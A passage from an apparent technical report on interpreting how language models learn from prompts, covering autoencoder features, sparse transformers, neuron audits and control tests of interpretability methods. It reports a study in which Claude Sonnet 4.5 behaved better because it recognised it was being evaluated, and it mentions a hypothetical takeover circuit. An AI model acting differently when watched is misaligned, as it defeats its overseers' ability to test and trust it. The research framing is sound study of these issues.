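Keeping the attention patterns fixed makes the calculation easy, because a head's output is then just a weighted sum. Through one head, a feature *f* at position *j* contributes to a later feature *g* at position *i* the amount

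$$z_{f,j} \times a_{ij} \times w_{fg}$$

where *z* is the feature's strength, *a* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *w* is a number that depends only on the weights. Take "3→5, 10→12, 7→" with some invented values. A feature for "2 more than the previous number" has a strength of 3 at both the 5 and the 12, a head at the last arrow gives each of them 40% of its attention, and *w* is 1. Each position then contributes 3 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 to a later "add 2" feature.

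The graph takes the 40% as given, so it does not explain why the head attends to the answers rather than the commas, or show whether it would attend less to a pair that breaks the pattern. This is a serious omission for in-context learning. In the small networks that count pairs of symbols, for example, a graph with fixed attention would correctly show the second head copying symbols. But the copying is trivial, and the graph would leave out the choice of which positions to copy from, which is most of the algorithm.

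### Explaining where a head looks

Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published a follow-up that traces attention through the interactions between features. The query and the key behind each share of attention both come from the residual stream, which an autoencoder can split into features. Multiplying out their product gives one term for every pair of features, apart from the autoencoder's errors:

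$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_f \sum_g z_{f,i}\; B_{fg}\; z_{g,j}$$

The number *B* depends only on the head's weights and measures how strongly the head matches feature *f* at the current position with feature *g* at the earlier one. In the head that counts pairs, *f* might be "this symbol is A", with a strength of 2, and *g* might be "the previous symbol was A", with a strength of 3. If *B* is 1.5 for these two features, they contribute 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 to the score. If all the other feature pairs together add 0.6, this one accounts for 94% of the score, and the researcher has found the right explanation.

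Breaking attention scores into pairs of features makes the graph much larger. With 100 active features at each position, every score has 10,000 terms, and there is a score for each head and each pair of positions. A high score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because each position's share depends on its score relative to the others, so a full explanation has to include the positions that receive little attention. The unlabelled part of the activations now enters the calculation twice, through the query and through the key.

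These are practical difficulties. The original graphs held attention fixed as a simplification, and a way to remove it can be worked out with ordinary algebra. But the result will be only as good as the features, which may or may not suit in-context learning.

### Features for detecting and carrying out a task

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this by trying to write function vectors from Gemma-1 2B, an early open model from Google, as sums of autoencoder features. When they passed a vector straight through the autoencoder, it returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had less effect on the model than the original. They attribute this partly to the way a function vector mixes activations from many prompts, which makes it unlike the activations the autoencoder was trained on.

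They then adjusted the feature strengths directly, so that the rebuilt vector made the model perform the task on prompts without examples, again with a penalty on total strength. This removed about 70% of the active features without weakening the effect. In other models and autoencoders, it removed 50% to 80%.

Some of the remaining features were easy to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues call one group task-execution features because they are active just before the model performs a task. In ordinary text, a feature for antonyms is active on the "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, 90% of these features' activity falls on the arrows. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually helped with a single task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Tasks that involved translating into English were an exception because they shared a general translation feature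 and needed another feature for the language.

In a search for circuits, Kharlapenko and colleagues found a complementary group, the task-detection features. These are active where an example has just completed the task, with 97% of their activity on the answers. When the researchers removed them, the task-execution features weakened substantially for most tasks. The effect was unusually weak for two tasks, one about people's professions and one about turning verbs into their "-ing" form.

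This fits what Hu and colleagues found in Llama-3, where the answers in the examples hold signals that the model collects at the last arrow. It also improves on a function vector by naming some of its components. But when Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the link between the two groups, they held the attention patterns fixed. The test therefore shows that the signal passes from one group to the other, but not how the model finds the answers to read.

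The circuits are also far from complete. A circuit of 500 nodes recovered 60% of the model's performance on average, where each node is a feature at one type of token, such as an arrow or an answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only the last eight of the model's 18 layers, because their approximations were poorer in the earlier layers and those layers mostly process individual tokens. If the model compares "hot" with "cold" in the earlier layers, the circuit leaves that step out. The researchers also added up each feature's effects over all tokens of the same type, so a circuit could not show whether one example changes how the model treats another, an effect that Bakalova and colleagues found in Gemma-2.

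Another concern is that the autoencoder learned its features from ordinary text, which is full of antonyms and translations, so unsurprisingly the model has features for them. Kharlapenko and colleagues point to evidence that models reorganize their representations of familiar objects to suit a new context. They suggest that when this happens, a feature may no longer correspond to the passages used to label it.

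### An autoencoder treats every position alike

Lubana and colleagues trace this worry to an assumption in the autoencoder's training objective. The objective scores each position in a text separately and adds up the scores. In Bayesian terms, the penalty on active features amounts to a prior over the features *z* at positions 1 to *T*:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

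where *R* is the penalty. Because this is a product with one factor per position, the prior treats the positions as independent. Knowing which features were active at one token would give no information about the next. The prior also implies that the number of active features should be about the same at the end of a long text as at the beginning.

Neither is true of language models. In two pretrained models, Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. They also found that activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that information accumulates as the model processes the text.

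A wrong prior can be harmless if the data outweigh it, but Lubana and colleagues prove that limiting an autoencoder to a few active features at a time has a drawback. If activations lie on a smooth shape with at least as many dimensions as there are features allowed, some neighbouring points must have different sets of active features. For example, Llama-3 uses a ten-hour clock for the units digit of a constant. An autoencoder that could activate only one feature at a time would need ten features for the ten positions. Their labels wouldn't show that 2 is next to 3, so someone who read only the labels would miss the clock, which is the useful part of the explanation. An autoencoder that could activate two at a time could cover the whole circle with four features (up, down, left and right).

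The most relevant experiment used a pattern that the model could have learned only from its prompt. Park and colleagues had devised the pattern by drawing a small graph and assigning an everyday word, such as "apple" or "car", to each node. A random walk along the graph's connections gives a list of words, and a model that reads enough of the list starts to predict only neighbours of the current word. Plotting the model's activations in two dimensions shows the graph's layout, even though nobody described it to the model.

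Lubana and colleagues looked for this layout in the output of ordinary autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and found only part of it. They also tried to change the model's prediction by moving its last activation to where another node should be. This never worked with the ordinary autoencoders' features. So the features rebuilt most of each activation but lost what the model had learned from its prompt.

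### A partial repair

Lubana and colleagues propose a repair that they call Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier positions and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},\,t} + x_{\text{new},\,t}$$

Only the new part has to consist of a few features that are independent from one position to the next. The overall approximation is about as accurate as an ordinary autoencoder's. The predictable part showed the layout of the word graph clearly, and moving an activation to another node changed the model's predictions in the expected way for four of the nine nodes. In conversations, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's, which the ordinary autoencoder's features did poorly.

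Four out of nine is better than none, but a repaired method should achieve more. The new part consists of features that researchers can label in the usual way. The predictable part, which contains what the model has gathered from context, is dense, so researchers can plot its shape but have no list of features to read. It made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction, measured by length. The method predicts this part with its own attention layer, so it does not show how the model computed that part.

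Lubana and colleagues stress that their method is only an example, and they did little to tune it. Training sometimes failed on Llama models until they changed how the features were selected, and the method worked best in the middle layers. They acknowledge that the new parts may not be independent either. Anthropic's interpretability team describes another approach it has tried, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, in *Circuits Updates* (2026), but presents the ideas there as preliminary. The independence assumption looks fixable, since autoencoders don't require it, but nobody has yet turned the features from these revised methods into a readable account of how a model learns from its prompt.

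### Directions that change during a conversation

Better features would still need labels that hold from one context to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a label can. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and recorded its activations as it read each possible answer. A simple classifier then found the direction in the activations that best separated true answers from false ones. They measured the separation with a margin,

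$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\varphi(q, \text{true answer}) - \varphi(q, \text{false answer})\right]$$

where φ is the classifier's score for a question and its answer. The margin is positive when true answers score higher. If the true answer to some question scores 3 and the false one −2, for example, that question adds 5.

In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The classifier's margin then turned negative for other questions too. The direction might have been tracking the answer that the prompt called for rather than truth, so they retrained the classifier with opposite-day prompts included. This forced it to find a direction that separated true from false answers in both settings.

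Then they had the model read a published conversation in which a language model discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The same thing happened with a conversation about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. When two characters argued for and against their own consciousness, the model's representations swung back and forth. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

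A developer who labelled this direction "true" based on short prompts would badly misinterpret parts of a long conversation. Steering is also unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the model along one direction could have dramatically different effects at different points in the conversation. They conclude that the results pose a challenge for sparse autoencoders, which rely on a feature keeping the same meaning throughout a context.

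But their results do not establish that the direction's meaning changed. It could have had one meaning throughout, perhaps "what the current speaker would sincerely assert". That matches the truth in a short factual prompt and differs from it when the speaker believes in chakras. Training on opposite-day prompts does not rule this out, since someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. Lampinen and colleagues find their results consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests, which is compatible with this interpretation.

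Whether the fault can be fixed depends on which explanation is right. If the direction has one meaning and the label was wrong, researchers can find a better label by testing features in long conversations as well as short passages. If the meaning depends on the context, a complete dictionary needs an entry for each feature in each kind of context, and it may no longer be short. The experiment used a direction found by a classifier, not features from an autoencoder. It shows that fixed meanings are unsafe to assume, but not how many autoencoder features would have the same problem.

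### Training a model to be readable

Some researchers avoid these problems by training a different model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

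The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not take over its function.

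The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the output of the second. The circuit therefore explains why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph with fixed attention does not.

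A more complicated circuit tracks a variable's type. In the code, a variable named "current" starts out as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose an operation that suits that type. One attention head copies the name to the place where the code creates the set. When the name appears again, another head uses the copy to find that place and retrieve the type. This works much like an induction head. It is in-context learning in a limited sense, because the model learns the type from its prompt.

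Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict an error. To close the right number of brackets, one model has to detect whether a list is nested inside another list. It averages the open brackets over all the tokens so far instead of counting them. In a simplified version, a flat list of 10 tokens with one open bracket gives 1/10, and a nested one with two open brackets gives 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. A nested list of 40 tokens gives only 2/40, below the threshold, so the model should treat it as flat. On longer lists, the model did fail to close both brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness, which suggests that the circuit captures something about them too.

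*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of ordinary models, including the small pretrained model Pythia-70m.

Transformers can therefore do some kinds of in-context retrieval in ways people can fully follow, which is evidence against the idea that attention over a prompt is inherently obscure. This does not show how Llama-3 works, because a network trained under pressure to be simple may learn a simpler algorithm than Llama-3 did. These tasks also require little learning from the prompt. The weights already contain the rule that a quotation ends with the mark that opened it, and the prompt supplies only the mark. Inferring "add 2" from example pairs would be a better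 test of in-context learning.

Sparse models are also hard to scale. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small networks, called bridges, that translate between the activations of the two. If the sparse model could replace parts of the ordinary one without changing its answers, researchers could use it to explain a model that people use. The results so far are preliminary.

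### Reading the neurons after all

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay claiming that ordinary networks never needed untangling. He argues that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts because researchers had poor tools and gave up too early on finding what the concepts had in common. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) has published long extracts from the essay.

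In a well-known example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responds to the faces of animals and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it as evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The objects it doesn't respond to are equally important evidence, because a vague enough label would fit anything.

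Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and branches out to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

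He also gives figures:

| Model | Neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 307,200 in the model | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Random sample of 500 | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

Mowshowitz rightly warns against reading the table as progress from 1.7% to 90%. The highest figure is for a newer and much larger model, and Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. For Qwen he also counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL come from different tools and probably from different standards of success. Sample size is a lesser concern, because with 500 neurons chance would move a figure of 70% by only about four percentage points either way.

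Still, if the labels are right, a new method has explained parts of GPT-2 XL that older methods left unexplained, which suggests that the opacity came from the tools. A stronger test would be to have other people predict from the labels how each neuron responds to new text, and to count how many equally good labels turn up in a network with random weights.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that explaining some of a neuron's behavior does not guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with one for socks. Knowing every neuron's main meaning would not rule this out, because there are so many combinations. Even if each neuron in GPT-2 XL could only be on or off, there would be about 47 billion possible pairs.

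Cammarata would presumably answer that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, where each identified piece limits what the others can be, and suspects that a whole network may be easier to understand than a single part of it. This is plausible for the main meanings, but less reassuring about the weak activations and side branches that his audits set aside, since a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on them.

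None of these figures measures in-context learning. The neurons in an MLP cannot compare "3→5" with "10→12" until attention has brought information from both to the same place. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also separates MLPs from attention in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He regards MLPs as fairly tractable already, but expects attention to need a different tool that decomposes the model's parameters.

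Readable neurons could still explain how Llama-3's later layers combine the code for the constant with the 7, which the existing account leaves out. MLPs probably do much of the combining. If most of their neurons have one clear meaning, researchers should be able to name the neurons involved and predict which wrong answer the model will give when they remove some of them. That would directly test Cammarata's claim, using a rule that a model learned from its prompt.

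### Why laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the largest groups in the field, had moved in the opposite direction ten months before Cammarata's essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team explained that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Nanda had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

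Some of the team's reasons concern the methods. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Autoencoders still made large errors, with no sign that these would disappear, and models compensated for ablations, which made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Most techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act over many steps. The team had also expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

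Other reasons concern the team's goals. The team mainly wants the arrival of AI as capable as people to go well, and it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It now picks a concrete problem, tries the simplest method first and measures success on that problem. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, where an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers there used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a vector associated with this awareness. When they subtracted the vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

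Jack Lindsey, first author of the study that used attribution graphs on Claude, leads the Anthropic team behind that work. Google DeepMind says the team follows its curiosity more freely than DeepMind's does, and looks for a practical application once it has found something. So even a group that built tools for tracing a model's computation has applied them to narrower problems.

These decisions are weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible. A team that wanted results within ten years would be right to work on something else if no complete account of in-context learning existed, but also if one existed and would take 15 years to find. DeepMind's team writes that it "can't rule out" that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time and investment. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan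 for how they will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples.

The technical complaints deserve more weight than the decision, because they describe obstacles that other people can check. Large approximation errors and compensation after ablations are problems for a complete account. But they are problems with autoencoders and interventions, and the team listed them before the neuron audits and most of the work on single weights. Barez and colleagues still count the search for complete mechanistic understanding among six current research directions. If many more groups abandoned it, there would be fewer attempts to learn from, and it would be harder to tell whether the remaining opacity came from the models or from a lack of effort.

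## Control tests of the interpretability methods

Researchers can check an interpretability method by running it on an untrained network, or on one so small that they can list every possible explanation. If the method produces a convincing account of the untrained network, or supports contradictory accounts of the small one, its results on Llama-3 are weaker evidence than they seem. Probes, autoencoders, circuit searches and interchange interventions have each failed at least one such test.

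### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many parts that some were bound to match the emotions by chance. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 unrelated measurements yield about 50 false discoveries.

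*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar failures in neural networks. Its simplest example is BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When this network processes sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews.

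The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with randomized ones instead of with guessing. If a researcher tries *B* randomized networks and the method scores at least as well on *m* of them as on the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

With 3 such networks out of 100, *p* is 4/101, or about 4%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests three published kinds of probe by comparing their results on trained and randomized networks, using 100 randomized networks for each kind. On film reviews, probes of every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes of the randomized versions. On parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than those of the randomized versions.

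The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. Here the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. The probe explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through random layers. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

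A probe that decodes the added number, 2, at the last arrow of the prompt "3→5, 10→12, 7→" also needs to be compared with a probe on a model with random weights, because even random attention heads bring some information about the pairs to that position.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model as trained, with its weights from before training, with all its weights redrawn at random, and with its trained embeddings but random weights elsewhere. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

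The researchers trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 of its features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a label for each feature from passages where it was active. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked and judged from the label whether those words activated the feature. A high score means the label predicts the feature's activity.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent vectors stayed near chance. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained versions. The scores were therefore worse at distinguishing trained models from random ones at larger sizes.

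The labels for random networks are often accurate, but there is little to explain. One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Text already has a sparse structure, because each passage uses only a few of the possible words, and random weights tend to preserve it. If an activation is *Dz*, where *z* is a short list of active concepts and *D* holds their directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

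$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The same concepts are active, only in new directions, and an autoencoder can find them again.

Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random networks differ in how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increases in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features become more abstract, while features in random models remain tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. They regard label scores as useful, but conclude that a high average score does not by itself show that the features reflect anything learned.

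Control tests on random networks weaken some of the evidence about in-context learning more than the rest. They cast less doubt on the task-execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found in Gemma, because adding those features helped the model perform tasks, and a random network has no such ability to restore.

### Thousands of explanations of one tiny network

Random-weight controls show when a method produces explanations for a network that has learned nothing, but not whether an explanation of a trained network is the only one that fits. To test this, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every circuit.

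They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly when run by themselves. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for ways to map them onto groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

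A hand-made network shows how contradictory accounts can fit. Suppose its last two hidden neurons take the values below, and its output is twice the first minus the second:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A researcher could say that the first neuron means "at least one input is 1", because it is above 0 in exactly those cases, and that the second means "both inputs are 1", because it reaches 4 only then. A colleague could swap these meanings, because the first neuron reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1. Both accounts fit every input, and in both the network outputs "at least one but not both".

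The researcher can test the two accounts by running the network on 0 and 1 but swapping in the value the first neuron has for 0 and 0. The output becomes 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as 0. If the neuron means "at least one", the swap turns it off, so the output should be 0. If it means "both", it was already off, so the output should have stayed at 1. It didn't, so the colleague's account is wrong.

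Interchange interventions are therefore a stricter test than matching activations, but in the experiment they did not narrow the accounts to one, since all 159 placements passed this test. The median number of explanations also rose quickly as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms.

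These totals probably overstate the number of distinct explanations, because a circuit still counts as perfect if it includes idle parts. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remain even among the minimal ones. However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn vastly more tasks, so the experiment does not show whether they have more explanations or fewer.

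### Two routes to the same answer

Some of the ambiguity comes from redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone makes a perfectly faithful circuit. Neither circuit is simpler, because they are the same size and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, and the matching intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

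Llama-3 may contain similar redundancy, since it still answered many addition prompts correctly after Hu and colleagues removed the information in the three heads they studied. A complete account would have to include any other routes the model uses to reach the answer.

### A patch that opens a new route

Interventions can also mislead by creating the effect the researcher is looking for. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute that began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues warned that patching might activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the model's normal behaviour.

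Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first equals the constant added in the prompt's examples, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always 0, although later layers would add twice its value to the answer if it changed. The model gets the constant in some other way. The two numbers are (2, 0) for the prompt "3→5, 10→12, 7→" and (5, 0) for an "add 5" prompt.

A researcher now swaps the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). This spreads the difference of 3 equally over the two numbers, so (2, 0) becomes (3.5, 1.5). The later layers add 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the answer rises from 9 to 12, so the model seems to store the constant along the diagonal. Either of two checks would expose this mistake. Swapping either number alone does not change the answer, and the second number never takes the value 1.5 in a normal run.

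Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024 that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if someone only wants control, but it is not enough for understanding, because we could not learn from the diagonal in this example where Llama-3 gets its 2.

This problem is less likely to affect Hu and colleagues' account than one that relies on searching for any direction that changes the answer. They use the six directions along which the heads' outputs vary most between constants, so these directions are unlikely to be dormant. Their test that amplifies one head in Llama-3.2-3B fivefold is more doubtful, because it may push the activations well outside their normal range.

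### How to match any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether swapping activations has the same effect as changing a variable in a proposed algorithm. The test requires a map from activations to variables. Researchers usually restrict this map to linear functions, so in practice they look for directions in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

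They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given a suitable map between them. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that suitable activations at any layer can produce any output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of texts is.

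The proof works because a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. If the activations preserve the whole prompt, the map can recover the prompt, calculate any variable the algorithm needs and output it as a separate number. The researcher changes that number, then runs the map in reverse to get activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. For a model that always answers "add *k*" prompts correctly, a researcher could use one map to appear to show that the model averages the differences between the pairs, and another to appear to show that it copies from the nearest example.

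Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small neural networks. On a task with only two possible answers, the maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with a random network. The researchers then tried sentences like the one about Mary, John and the store on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% on random models of every size, although those models could not do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the experiments went beyond what it proves.

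But the maps had partly memorized the names. A map trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end of the model's training.

### What could justify restricting the map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) acknowledges that, if any map is allowed, every network that meets minimal conditions implements every algorithm. It adds that this plausibly holds for all the earlier causal accounts of implementation in philosophy too. The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, but a restriction needs a better reason than that it gives sensible results.

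The architecture gives one reason to prefer linear maps. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can directly read information that lies along a direction. The network can use information encoded in a more complex way only if it can decode it, and a powerful map may do decoding that the network never does. This does not make linear maps correct, because Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. They find the case for linear maps intuitive in their own experiment but admit that they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

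Restricting a method to linear maps can be less severe than it sounds. Llama-3, for example, represents the units digit on a circle, like a clock with ten hours. No single direction captures the circle, but it lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out.

Another option is to allow any map but count it as part of the explanation. "Average the differences" is a short algorithm, but if finding the average in the activations takes an eight-layer neural network, the full explanation is not short. This approach fits the question about black boxes, since a compact description is what we lack. It also explains why the theorem does not make every network understandable, because the matches it guarantees may be as complicated as the network itself. Researchers would still have to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity. The same debate arose over probes, and Sutter and colleagues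 report that nobody settled it.

### Controls for a claim about in-context learning

These experiments mostly concerned film reviews, names and logic gates, but their lessons apply to learning from a prompt. A claimed mechanism for the number prompt should pass at least these controls:

- *Random weights.* The researcher repeats the entire analysis on randomized versions of the model. This is a serious test for probes, feature labels and flexible maps. It is too easy for an intervention that has to produce the right answer, since a random network never answers 9 reliably. Randomizing only some layers, or using a half-trained version of the model, gives a harder comparison.
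- *Shuffled examples.* The prompt keeps its numbers and arrows but loses the rule, as in "3→12, 10→5, 7→". A head that responds in the same way to this prompt carries the format and not the constant.
- *Held-out tasks.* The researcher fixes the heads, directions and map, then tests them on constants, number ranges and prompt formats that played no part in the search.
- *Rival algorithms.* The researcher writes down the alternatives first and picks prompts on which they disagree. For "3→5, 10→18, 7→", averaging the differences gives 12 and copying from the nearest example gives 15. Adding up clock positions gives a number ending in 7.
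- *Normal activations.* Inserted values should stay within the range that occurs in ordinary runs, and the researcher should also swap their components one at a time.

Existing studies have used these controls unevenly. Dai and colleagues' claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning largely failed the comparison with random weights. Todd and colleagues built shuffled examples into their search for function vectors. Hu and colleagues held out five of their 30 constants, but did not test their account on prompts where rival algorithms give different outputs. Bakalova and colleagues did test a rival algorithm by replacing the examples that Gemma would have used for matching, and found little change. Gibson and colleagues came closest to using the full set, but they worked with small networks and could list all the plausible strategies in advance.

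The computation required is a poor reason to leave out controls. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many controls need no retraining, and some need only a single run of the model. A test with twenty randomized networks can give a *p*-value as low as 1/21, or just under 5%.

### Which failures better practice would cure

Most of the failures are mistakes of method. Correcting for multiple tests removes chance correlations, and comparisons with random networks expose inflated probe and label scores. Testing a map on new names shows whether it only fits the names it was trained on. Checking inserted activations catches many patches that activate dormant pathways. These controls require no new theory, and the failures they address don't suggest that in-context learning itself is obscure.

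Redundant routes are harder to tell apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if at least one explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. In the network with two copies, only one circuit still fit after one extra kind of intervention. In a large model, the routes may take over from each other only on certain prompts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them. Better tools could still help, because researchers can intervene anywhere in an open model as often as they like.

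No tool can settle which maps to allow by measuring the network further, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem holds even when every weight and activation is known. We have to decide what counts as encoding a variable, based on criteria such as what later layers can read or how long the whole description is.

Some explanations may also predict the same result for every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having two ways to calculate planetary orbits does not make the orbits a black box to physicists. If two accounts of how Llama-3 adds 2 were equivalent in this sense, either would give us the understanding we want. Averaging differences and adding clock positions are not equivalent. Until someone tests them on prompts where their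 predictions differ, a careful report would list both as possible.

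## Proofs and arguments that some explanations are out of reach

Controls can show that an explanation is wrong, but they don't guarantee that anyone can find a correct one. Some researchers have proved that certain questions about neural networks have no general solution, or none that is feasible to compute. Others argue informally that large models are too complicated to explain. These proofs and arguments concern different tasks, such as finding the smallest circuit or predicting every answer, so for each one we have to ask whether explaining in-context learning requires that task.

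### Finding the smallest circuit

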